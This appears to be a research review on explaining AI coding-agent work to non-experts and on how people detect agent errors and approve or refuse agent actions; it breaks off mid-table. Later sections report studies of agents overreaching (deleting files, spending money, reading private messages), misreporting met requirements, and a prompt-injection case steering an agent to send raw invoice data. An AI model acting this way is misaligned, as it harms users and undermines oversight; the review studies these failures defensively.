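An environment variable is a setting that a program reads when it runs, and exit code 1 means only that a step failed. A developer could receive this version:

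> The deployment stopped because SMS_API_KEY is missing from production. Add it to the production secrets and rerun.

A novice programmer needs more help:

> The new version did not go live because a setting called SMS_API_KEY does not exist in production yet. The app reads this setting to get the key from your messaging company that it needs to send texts. To fix this, you can create a key in your messaging account, save it under that exact name on your platform's secrets page, and deploy again. The key should not go in the code, where other people could read it.

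An owner who cannot code has other concerns:

> The update did not go live. Patients can still book, but text reminders are off, and 23 patients with appointments tomorrow have not received one. You may want to phone them today. To turn reminders back on, the system needs a new key from your messaging company. You can create one and paste it here, or forward this message to Dana, who set up the account.

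The developer's version omits the exit code and explains the repair, but it does not help anyone who does not know what production secrets are. The novice's version explains the terms and warns against a tempting shortcut. It is also about four times as long and includes more details that could be wrong. For example, the platform may not have a page with the name it gives.

The owner's version explains what the failure means for the clinic and what to do about it today, but it leaves out the name of the setting, so the owner cannot search for the error or compare the explanation with the log. Dana would need the original message too, so the software should attach it.

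None of those consequences is in the log. To write the message, the software has to check that the booking page works, count tomorrow's patients and look up who Dana is. A model that received only the log would have to leave these facts out or invent them. Tailoring an explanation to a non-expert therefore requires information from outside the log as well as simpler wording.

Wording still affects how satisfied people are. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 people, who wanted short, concrete and neutral explanations at about the reading level of a newspaper, preferably with a named person or team to contact. The researchers built these preferences into a writing tool for developers. In a second study, 17 participants preferred explanations written with the tool in 117 of 204 comparisons, preferred those written without it in 54, and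 rated the two equally in 33. The developers received the same facts in both conditions, so the result concerns the writing, not the explanations' accuracy.

### Explanations from issue trackers

People also need explanations when software works as intended. The reasons for its behaviour are often in an issue tracker, a website where developers discuss faults and planned changes. *From Issues to Insights* (Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses more than 10,000 issues from Mattermost, an open-source messaging platform. When someone asks a question, the system searches the closed issues and selects the 15 most relevant passages. A language model then answers, with instructions to use only those passages and to indicate when they are not enough.

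The researchers tested five small language models on ten questions and took the correct answers from Mattermost's official documentation. Another model, Granite 3.1, scored the results from 0 to 1. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for similarity to the correct answers, from 0.98 to 1.00 for helpfulness, and from 0.86 to 1.00 for what the researchers call faithfulness, which is whether an answer keeps to the retrieved passages. The faithfulness score doesn't measure whether an answer identifies what produced a decision.

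On ten questions unrelated to Mattermost, the best model scored 0.97 for faithfulness. The worst scored 0.20 because it answered from general knowledge instead of indicating that the passages were irrelevant.

No person judged these answers, and Granite was also one of the five models tested, so it graded its own answers. To check the grading, Pöttgen and colleagues paired each question with the correct answer to a different question. The similarity scores should have fallen to about zero, but for one model the score was still 0.23. The study shows that the method is feasible, but not that users would understand or benefit from the explanations.

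The method also depends on developers having written down their reasons. An app that a clinic owner made with an agent probably has no issue tracker, and the nearest equivalent is the owner's conversation with the agent.

### Explanations from app reviews

Complaints in app stores show what puzzles users. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) selected 58 reviews of the music app Spotify whose writers needed something explained. ChatGPT 3.5 summarised each review, turned it into a requirement beginning "The system must explain", and then wrote an explanation that the app could display. Four engineers whose job at an industrial company includes specifying what software must do wrote their own requirements and explanations for the same reviews.

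Fourteen users then chose between the two explanations for each review without knowing who wrote which. They chose the engineers' version 447 times and ChatGPT's 365 times. They often disagreed, and their agreement score of 0.16 was not far above chance. They were unanimous on only three reviews, and chose the engineers' version each time.

Correctness was among the most common reasons for choosing an explanation, but the researchers defined it to include "perceived correctness" where participants lacked the knowledge to judge. The engineers had not worked on Spotify, and ChatGPT received no information about how the app works internally, so nobody in the study could confirm that a user's preferred explanation of, for example, why a playlist had changed was true.

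Eight other engineers compared the requirements and showed a clearer preference for the human-written ones, by 296 choices to 168. This suggests that ChatGPT was worse at deciding what the app should explain than at writing the explanation.

### Clearer messages and successful repairs

Asking people to repair a fault is a more useful test of an explanation than asking what they think of it. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) did both with 103 people who had used Python. Each participant received a short faulty program with either the standard error message, a concise rewrite with a hint, or a longer rewrite explaining the likely cause. A small language model wrote both kinds of rewrite. Participants had three attempts to repair the program.

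| Message | Less skilled participants who succeeded | More skilled participants who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 of 13 (46%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Concise rewrite | 7 of 13 (54%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Longer rewrite | 5 of 12 (42%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |

Participants rated the concise rewrite as easier to read and less demanding than the standard message, but neither rewrite produced a statistically significant improvement in repairs. The longer rewrite was meant to help less skilled people, but that group did slightly worse with it, by a margin of one person. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit, especially for the more skilled participants, but it shows that higher ratings don't guarantee better repairs.

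For one of the four programs, the standard error message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewrites identified the right one. Three of nine participants repaired the program with the standard message, compared with 11 of 17 with a rewrite. These numbers are also too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that an explanation might help when it adds new information. It makes sense that this would help more than clearer wording.

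Porbeck and colleagues scored explanations on six criteria, including whether they identified the problem and described a coherent chain of causes. Repairs tended to be more successful when explanations scored higher, but the lowest-scoring explanations could be worse than none. A language model made the repairs, so the result may not apply to people.

### Whether non-technical readers can name the cause

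Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, asked ten software developers and ten people in non-engineering roles, such as design and product management, to work out why a coding agent had failed at programming exercises. Each participant saw one failure as a raw log, another with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and a third as a structured report with a diagram and recommendations.

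| What participants saw | Accuracy on the cause, non-technical | Accuracy on the cause, technical | Confidence, non-technical (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 18% | 42% | 2.1 |
| Log and chatbot's explanation | 52% | 68% | 4.2 |
| Structured report | 76% | 89% | 5.6 |

This is the most encouraging result for non-experts because it measures what they understood. With the structured report, they did better than developers who had only the log, and they proposed better repairs. One participant said of ordinary chatbots, "I still don't know what to tell my team to change," which is why the recommendations mattered.

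The evidence is still weak. Each figure comes from ten people, with one failure per person. The report also stated the cause, so participants could answer correctly by repeating it. The system behind the report had misclassified 6 of the 32 failures that Joshi collected, but the experiment did not test how people respond to a wrong report. Non-technical readers might repeat a wrong cause as confidently as a correct one.

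*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) partly tests this with 21 people who had experience with the type of network behind language models. Each chose repairs for four faults, two with a diagnosis from a trained classifier and two without. They were right 83 percent of the time with a diagnosis and 57 percent without one. For three of the faults, the diagnosis identified the right part of the network but gave the wrong cause. On those faults, participants still chose correctly in 26 of 33 cases with the diagnosis, compared with 16 of 30 without it.

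These participants could combine a partly wrong diagnosis with the logs and their own knowledge. A clinic owner has much less to check a wrong diagnosis against. If the explanation attributed the missing reminders to a fault at the messaging company, the owner might spend the afternoon calling the company while the key was still missing from production.

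## Whether explanations help people find errors in finished work

Before coding agents existed, researchers studied how people come to believe wrong explanations that sound right. In a typical experiment, people answer questions with advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and some of them also receive an explanation of the advice. A useful explanation should lead people to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Most of these experiments used everyday judgements, such as whether a review is positive. Two studies from 2026 examined people reviewing an agent's finished work.

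### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in the early evidence for explanations. Several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice, but the system alone was more accurate than they were. In one of them, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time, the system 87 percent, and the two together 75 percent. When the system is more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, even if they have understood nothing.

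Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge reviews of beers or books, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the system's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words that had influenced the system or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

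On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the system 84 percent. Together they reached 89 percent without explanations and 88 percent with an explanation of the system's answer. The explanations raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern. Participants preferred explanations by human experts, but those did not significantly improve accuracy either.

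In a sample of participants' comments, only 17 people, about 5 percent of those who had explanations, described using them to test the system's reasoning. More people, 29, used the highlighted words to read faster.

With the book reviews, however, explaining the system's wrong answers improved accuracy by 5 percent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the system less. Explanations may be less risky when readers can recognise an error without help, but a clinic owner can seldom do that with code.

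### Explanations that save the reader work

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for such disappointing results. In earlier experiments, checking an explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a whole passage to check an AI's answer to a comprehension question could answer it unaided with about the same effort.

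Five studies with 731 people used mazes to test this idea. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and an AI system suggested an answer, which was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake.

The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which take a long time to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Routes that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more than a written description such as "left, up, right, up". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers paid more for correct answers, which suggests that overreliance is partly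 a choice about effort.

The researchers had made sure that every wrong route crossed a wall, so these explanations gave people a visible mistake to find. An agent's message often contains no visible mistake even when the work is wrong, as with the reassuring message about the clinic's booking system.

### The cost of checking as an inequality

The cost argument can be put as an inequality. A person checks a piece of work when

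> believed chance of an error × loss if nobody finds it > cost of checking

Suppose an agent has finished changing the clinic's booking system, and the platform will keep the old data for another seven days. If the change has damaged the bookings and nobody notices within that time, the clinic loses $2,000. The owner thinks there is a 5 percent chance of this, so the expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100. An engineer would charge $150 to check the work, so the owner doesn't have it checked. (All of these numbers are invented.)

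To explain the change, the agent could show next week's appointments beside a copy from before the change. The owner could compare the two in a few minutes, at a cost of about $10. Instead, or as well, the agent could describe how carefully it had tested everything, which might lower the owner's estimate of the risk to 0.4 percent.

| What the agent adds | Believed chance of an error | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Does the owner check? |
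|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $100 | $150 | No |
| The two lists of appointments | 5% | $100 | $10 | Yes |
| The account of its testing | 0.4% | $8 | $150 | No |
| Both | 0.4% | $8 | $10 | No |

The lists help by lowering the cost of checking. The account of the testing does harm by making the owner think an error is less likely. In the last row, this cancels the benefit of the lists, even though the owner has them on the screen. Whether skipping the check is a mistake depends on the real chance of an error. If one change in ten damages the bookings, the ten bad changes in every 100 would cost $20,000 if nobody found them, while comparing the lists for all 100 would cost $1,000.

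The inequality assumes that a check always finds the error. Many checks don't, so a more realistic version needs another factor:

> believed chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × loss > cost of checking

A test reminder, for example, costs almost nothing but has no chance of revealing damage to old bookings.

People don't do this arithmetic, and some researchers emphasize habits of thought instead, such as trusting advice because it comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think before they could see the AI's explanation, for instance by making them wait. People then accepted less wrong advice, but also less right advice, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. That result fits either view. The inequality is still useful for asking whether a particular message makes checking easier or only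 makes it seem unnecessary.

### What the reviews of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. Hedges' g, which reviews of this research usually report, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

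Who was better at the task mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. A clinic owner judging code is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, but is closer to the people classifying birds when the thing to judge is a list of appointments.

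The same researchers have since built a review that updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. The October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As in the earlier review, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. The comparison with people alone also has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues pointed out, since people can gain simply by agreeing more often with a system that is better than they are.

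*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) more directly compares advice with an explanation to the same kind of advice without one, using experiments with 7,706 participants from a review of 27 articles. On average, the explanations improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

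### Learning whether the advice was right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these averages hide the importance of feedback. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision. People who received explanations did worse than the better of human or AI alone when they didn't get this feedback (g = −0.31), but tended to do better when they did (g = 0.30).

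The favourable figure rests on only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the figure. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer. Their participants and the AI did better together than either did alone, as Berger and colleagues would expect, but the explanations did not add to the gain.

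The idea is still plausible, because people learn from feedback how often the advice is wrong. In the inequality, feedback moves the believed chance of an error towards the real one. A silent defect gives no such feedback, so the owner may take months of apparent success as evidence that the agent is reliable before discovering the damage.

### Explanations in fluent language

Many of the older experiments explained advice with highlighted words or charts. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph instead, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that such fluent text may make people more likely to rely on a system too much.

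An experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) supports the warning. Participants who saw only an AI's predictions could partly tell which were accurate, and relied on those more. Adding explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions as much as on accurate ones, and sometimes more, without making decisions meaningfully more accurate. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* similarly reports that recommendations improved people's decisions until researchers added a written rationale.

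*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the paper cautions against concluding that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between the two.

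Feeling that one understands an explanation does little to prevent overreliance on a system. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanations, including an assistant that people could question. Participants' overreliance increased, partly because they felt they understood more and trusted the system more. Those who actually understood which facts affected the system's output made better decisions, though they also relied on it more.

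The results for people without specialist knowledge are mixed. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay people who interpreted radiology reports with advice from an AI made more accurate final decisions when the advice came with an explanation. This is encouraging because a radiology report is about as technical to a patient as a log is to a clinic owner. In another study, reported by the health-technology publication DHInsights, explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of physicians, who had the medical knowledge to judge what they read, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better.

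### Three ways of showing an agent's work

An agent's completion report leaves out most of what the agent did, and the full record is too long for most people to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked for a level of detail between the two. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and records its steps with descriptions and screenshots.

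In the opening study, participants gave the agent everyday tasks and could follow or correct its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In the most common fault, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one. This happened to six people, and only three noticed. Another participant asked the agent to add food to an online basket and believed its log, which listed three items, although the basket contained two.

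The researchers then tried three summaries of the record. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | What it contained | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps as connected boxes | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | A short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
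| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The flowchart was least effective at exposing errors, and participants' comments suggest why. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's method was reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan can still fail at one step, such as when the agent reads the wrong price, and the flowchart does not show this.

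The specification drew participants' attention to the result. They particularly liked seeing the assumptions, such as a family wanting no guest passes, because these showed where the agent could have chosen differently. But the specification took longest to use, and some people found it confusing without the sequence of steps. The figures are also uncertain because each summary came with different tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

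### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. Participants could click on a requirement to go straight to the relevant step, screenshot or website. Twelve new participants used this interface for four tasks and the ordinary record for another four. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary one (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new interface and 72.9 percent with the ordinary one (g = 0.18), a difference of two judgements out of 48. The study was too small to establish either difference firmly.

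The reported averages also imply that participants found no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary record, missing 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The two extra correct judgements came entirely from right answers, because participants rejected two of these with the ordinary record and none with the new interface.

The new interface made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record (g = 0.85). The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement.

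The inequality may explain the result. Links to the evidence made checking easier, but the ticks probably also made participants think an error was less likely. An interface could keep the links and show a tick only when a separate program had confirmed that the requirement was met. Another limit of the study is that participants could use the web to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a benefit. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, and a clinic owner could not repeat a database change by hand.

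### Silent defects in code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people reviewing code. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions for tasks such as totalling members' charges or merging overlapping class times. The researchers controlled what the agent produced, and each participant worked under every condition twice.

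| Condition | The agent's code | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that explains the problem |

Participants had to get the checks to pass before handing in their work. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could read and change the code, run it with their own examples, or ask the agent questions.

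Participants found and repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, or 79 percent, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect.

Programming skill made a large difference. The six people who rated themselves as beginners resolved two of their 12 silent defects (16.7 percent), while the 23 intermediate programmers resolved 39.1 percent and the seven advanced programmers 57.1 percent. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better than others at finding these errors.

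Even the beginners in the study could read and write simple Python scripts, which the clinic owner cannot do. The owner would presumably find fewer defects by reading code, although the study did not test anyone like that. The study also varied the defects but not the explanations, so it cannot show whether a better message from the agent would have helped.

### Where the checks broke down

Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so they did not miss the defects through lack of effort. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far these efforts got.

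| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some additional check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Two more participants repaired a defect without testing for a particular risk, bringing the total to 28. People most often failed early, when they made general checks such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five cases, people had output on their screens that revealed the defect but did not understand it.

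The billing task shows why the choice of test mattered. The program was supposed to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version also ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a careful test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. A charge of $50 followed by a refund of $50 would, because the total should be zero and the program would report $50.

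One participant had the agent write tests and then ran them, but this did not solve the problem. Such tests can be useful only if the person knows what they cover and omit. If the agent overlooked refunds in the code, it may overlook them in the tests too.

People who repaired a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Part of that difference is the time needed for the repair. Those who made the repair also spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and messages could therefore mistake the most careful reviewers for inactive ones.

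### The short effect of a visible failure

A visible failure gave participants a reason to be suspicious, but the effect seems to have faded quickly, perhaps because a single success was enough to restore their trust. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between.

The comparison is weak because only six people were in the group with a correct task in between. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this. Overall, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after encountering a visible failure, at 39 and 40 percent. They call the evidence suggestive.

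If the effect is real, it is a problem for owners of software that usually works. If an agent made one visible mistake a month, its owner would be alert for perhaps a day afterward, and most silent defects would appear during the long periods when nothing seemed wrong. A reminder to check would therefore have to come with the risky change itself.

Participants did better after the researchers told them, three tasks in, how their solutions had done. They resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51 percent in the second. Their tests were better at exposing the defects, and they were better at recognising what the results meant, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the improvement also fits the argument by Berger and colleagues that people need feedback to learn when to distrust an AI.

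### Confidence as a measure of oversight

Participants improved after feedback, but their confidence ratings hardly changed. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, confidence in wrong judgements rose while the number of missed errors stayed the same. Asking customers whether they feel confident about an agent's work will therefore tell a company little about whether they could find a mistake in it.

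Asking people how thoroughly they checked may work better, provided the company compares each answer with that person's usual rating. In the coding study, sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they succeeded. Comparing ratings between people was less useful because people use such scales differently.

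*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging AI support by how well people perform and recover from errors, as well as by their confidence and trust. A company could do this by planting known errors in a copy of a customer's software and counting how many the customer finds with different messages. The test would also need to include correct changes, because otherwise a useless message that led people to reject every change would get a perfect score.

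### Tests that require no programming

Someone who cannot program could easily understand some of the silent defects that programmers missed. For example, a gym owner knows that a full refund should leave a member owing nothing. Only 1 of 12 participants resolved the defect in the timetable program, which merged two classes if one began when the other ended. A gym owner knows that a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven are separate, and could see the mistake by entering them.

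The owner would have to think of these tests, though, and an explanation could help with that. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems could make clear what a passing check establishes and point out requirements that nobody has tested. For the billing program, the agent could write:

> The tests covered charges and cancellations, but not refunds. You can test refunds by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member. The total should be zero.

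This message gives the owner an easy check that is likely to reveal the defect, and it does not suggest that the work is probably fine. It also leaves the code to the agent and the judgment of the result to the owner, which is what each does best. The *AutoAnalysis* review found better results when people and AI divided the work in some way, although that finding is exploratory too. Neither of the 2026 studies tested a message like this one.

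The main weakness of an agent's own list of what it has left untested is that the agent may not notice every gap. Some participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worried about this when they saw a very short list of assumptions. The software could instead list every rule in the gym owner's original request and leave a blank beside each one that no test covers. A blank beside "subtract refunds" would show the owner where to look, even if the agent had forgotten about refunds.

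## Whether explanations help people refuse bad actions before they run

A gym owner can test a billing program after it is built, but has to answer an approval prompt before the action runs. Two experiments from 2026 measured how well people judge actions in advance. One compared ways of giving an agent permission, and the other compared ways of explaining a request.

### Three ways of giving permission

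Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents. The agents mostly either interrupted users with frequent prompts or had a language model review actions in a way users could hardly see or influence. Six of the 21 research proposals they surveyed let users write rules in plain language instead.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared all three arrangements. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, from sorting the morning's email to booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested, which Yan calls overreach. These seven included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting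 an old work timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, so the groups differed only in how they made decisions. The first group decided whether to allow each action. For the second, a language model had already cleared eight necessary actions, and participants decided on the remaining ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the third group chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

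| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. The necessary actions nearly always went ahead in all three groups.

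### Results that Yan had planned to test

Yan publicly registered the main analyses before collecting data, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most favourable comparison afterwards. Two registered predictions favoured the rules, but the results supported neither. The rules did not reliably save time compared with approving every action when the time spent writing the rules was included. The actions that ran under the rules also matched participants' earlier stated preferences no better than those that ran under automated review.

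The amount of overreach blocked was also a registered outcome. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimated that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Yan later added a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, and only the difference from requiring approval for every action remained statistically reliable.

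One possible weakness is that Yan assigned the later participants only to the rules group, to bring it closer in size to the others. But the gaps were slightly larger among the earlier participants, who were assigned randomly.

### Why the rules blocked less

The explanation for this result comes from exploratory analyses, which Yan did not register in advance. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules postponed the decision.

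| Rule | Times chosen | Overreach actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Choosing "ask me first" cannot explain the gap by itself, because people who decided on every action also judged case by case but said yes less often. Participants approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw when they decided on every action, 46 percent under automated review and 67 percent under their own rules. The approval rate was highest under participants' own rules for each of the seven actions. For example, 59 percent of those prompted about the timesheet under their own rules allowed the assistant to delete it permanently, compared with 35 percent of those who decided on every action.

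Some of this difference could come from who received the prompts. People who chose "never" for deletions saw no prompts about them, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. But this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. If the rules group had been as willing to approve overreach as the group that decided every action, it would have approved about 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 that led to a prompt, the approval rate for prompts would have been 50 percent, well below 67 percent.

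Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so the rest of the difference is unexplained. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, including the one that blocked least.

Approving overreach was also not always a mistake. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it. The call exceeded the assistant's instructions, but many travellers would welcome it. The cases in which people acted against their own stated wishes are more worrying. Before the simulated day began, participants had answered "never" to questions matching 56 of the overreach actions that later led to a prompt under their rules, yet they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking.

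### Rules that settle a decision in advance

Choosing "Ask me first" only postpones the decision between "do it automatically" and "never", although it looks like a cautious compromise. Yan suggests that software should show people examples of the prompts they will receive before they choose that option.

Still, "ask me first" was a reasonable choice for rules this broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, and participants' "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. In the private information category, every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything necessary. Even there, 23 of 35 people chose "ask me first", but they could not have known which actions would come up that day.

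Narrower rules could avoid some of these problems. A clinic owner could tell an agent never to remove a future appointment unless a patient has cancelled it. That rule would have stopped the deletion of the appointments table without blocking other changes to the booking system. The owner could write it without knowing what a table is, but would first have to realise that an update might delete appointments.

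Software could also propose such rules by learning from past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how 205 people wanted an assistant to share their data. Participants often gave it too much or too little access, but their preferences were fairly consistent in similar situations. A model predicted their decisions with 85 percent accuracy. The danger for clinic owners is that a model trained on their approvals would also learn from those they gave without thinking.

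A rule also needs software that recognises when it applies. In a separate technical test, Yan had a language model categorise tools from their descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the system failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in the blocked category. It classified tools by what they could do in general, not by what a particular request would do. This is a serious limitation for databases because an agent can use the same tool to count appointments and to delete them. The clinic's rule would work better if the software tried the change on a copy of the database and counted the appointments before and after.

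### Four ways of presenting a request

Yan kept the descriptions the same and varied how people gave permission. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, instead varied the information in the prompts. All 80 of their participants approved or refused requests one at a time.

In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Outside content steers the agent into copying the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

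The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four interfaces:

- The conventional prompt briefly described the action.
- The exact-action prompt added the details of the operation, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
- The consequence statement contained the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant ones in a short summary above the buttons. In the invoice example, it explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor.

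Participants still had to compare the action with their instruction, because the consequence statement did not mention that the action broke it. They could also open the log entries behind the summary. Because the last two interfaces contained the same facts, any difference in results between them should come from how the facts were organised.

Each person made 12 decisions, 960 in total, about email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were legitimate and half would have broken the user's instructions.

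| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
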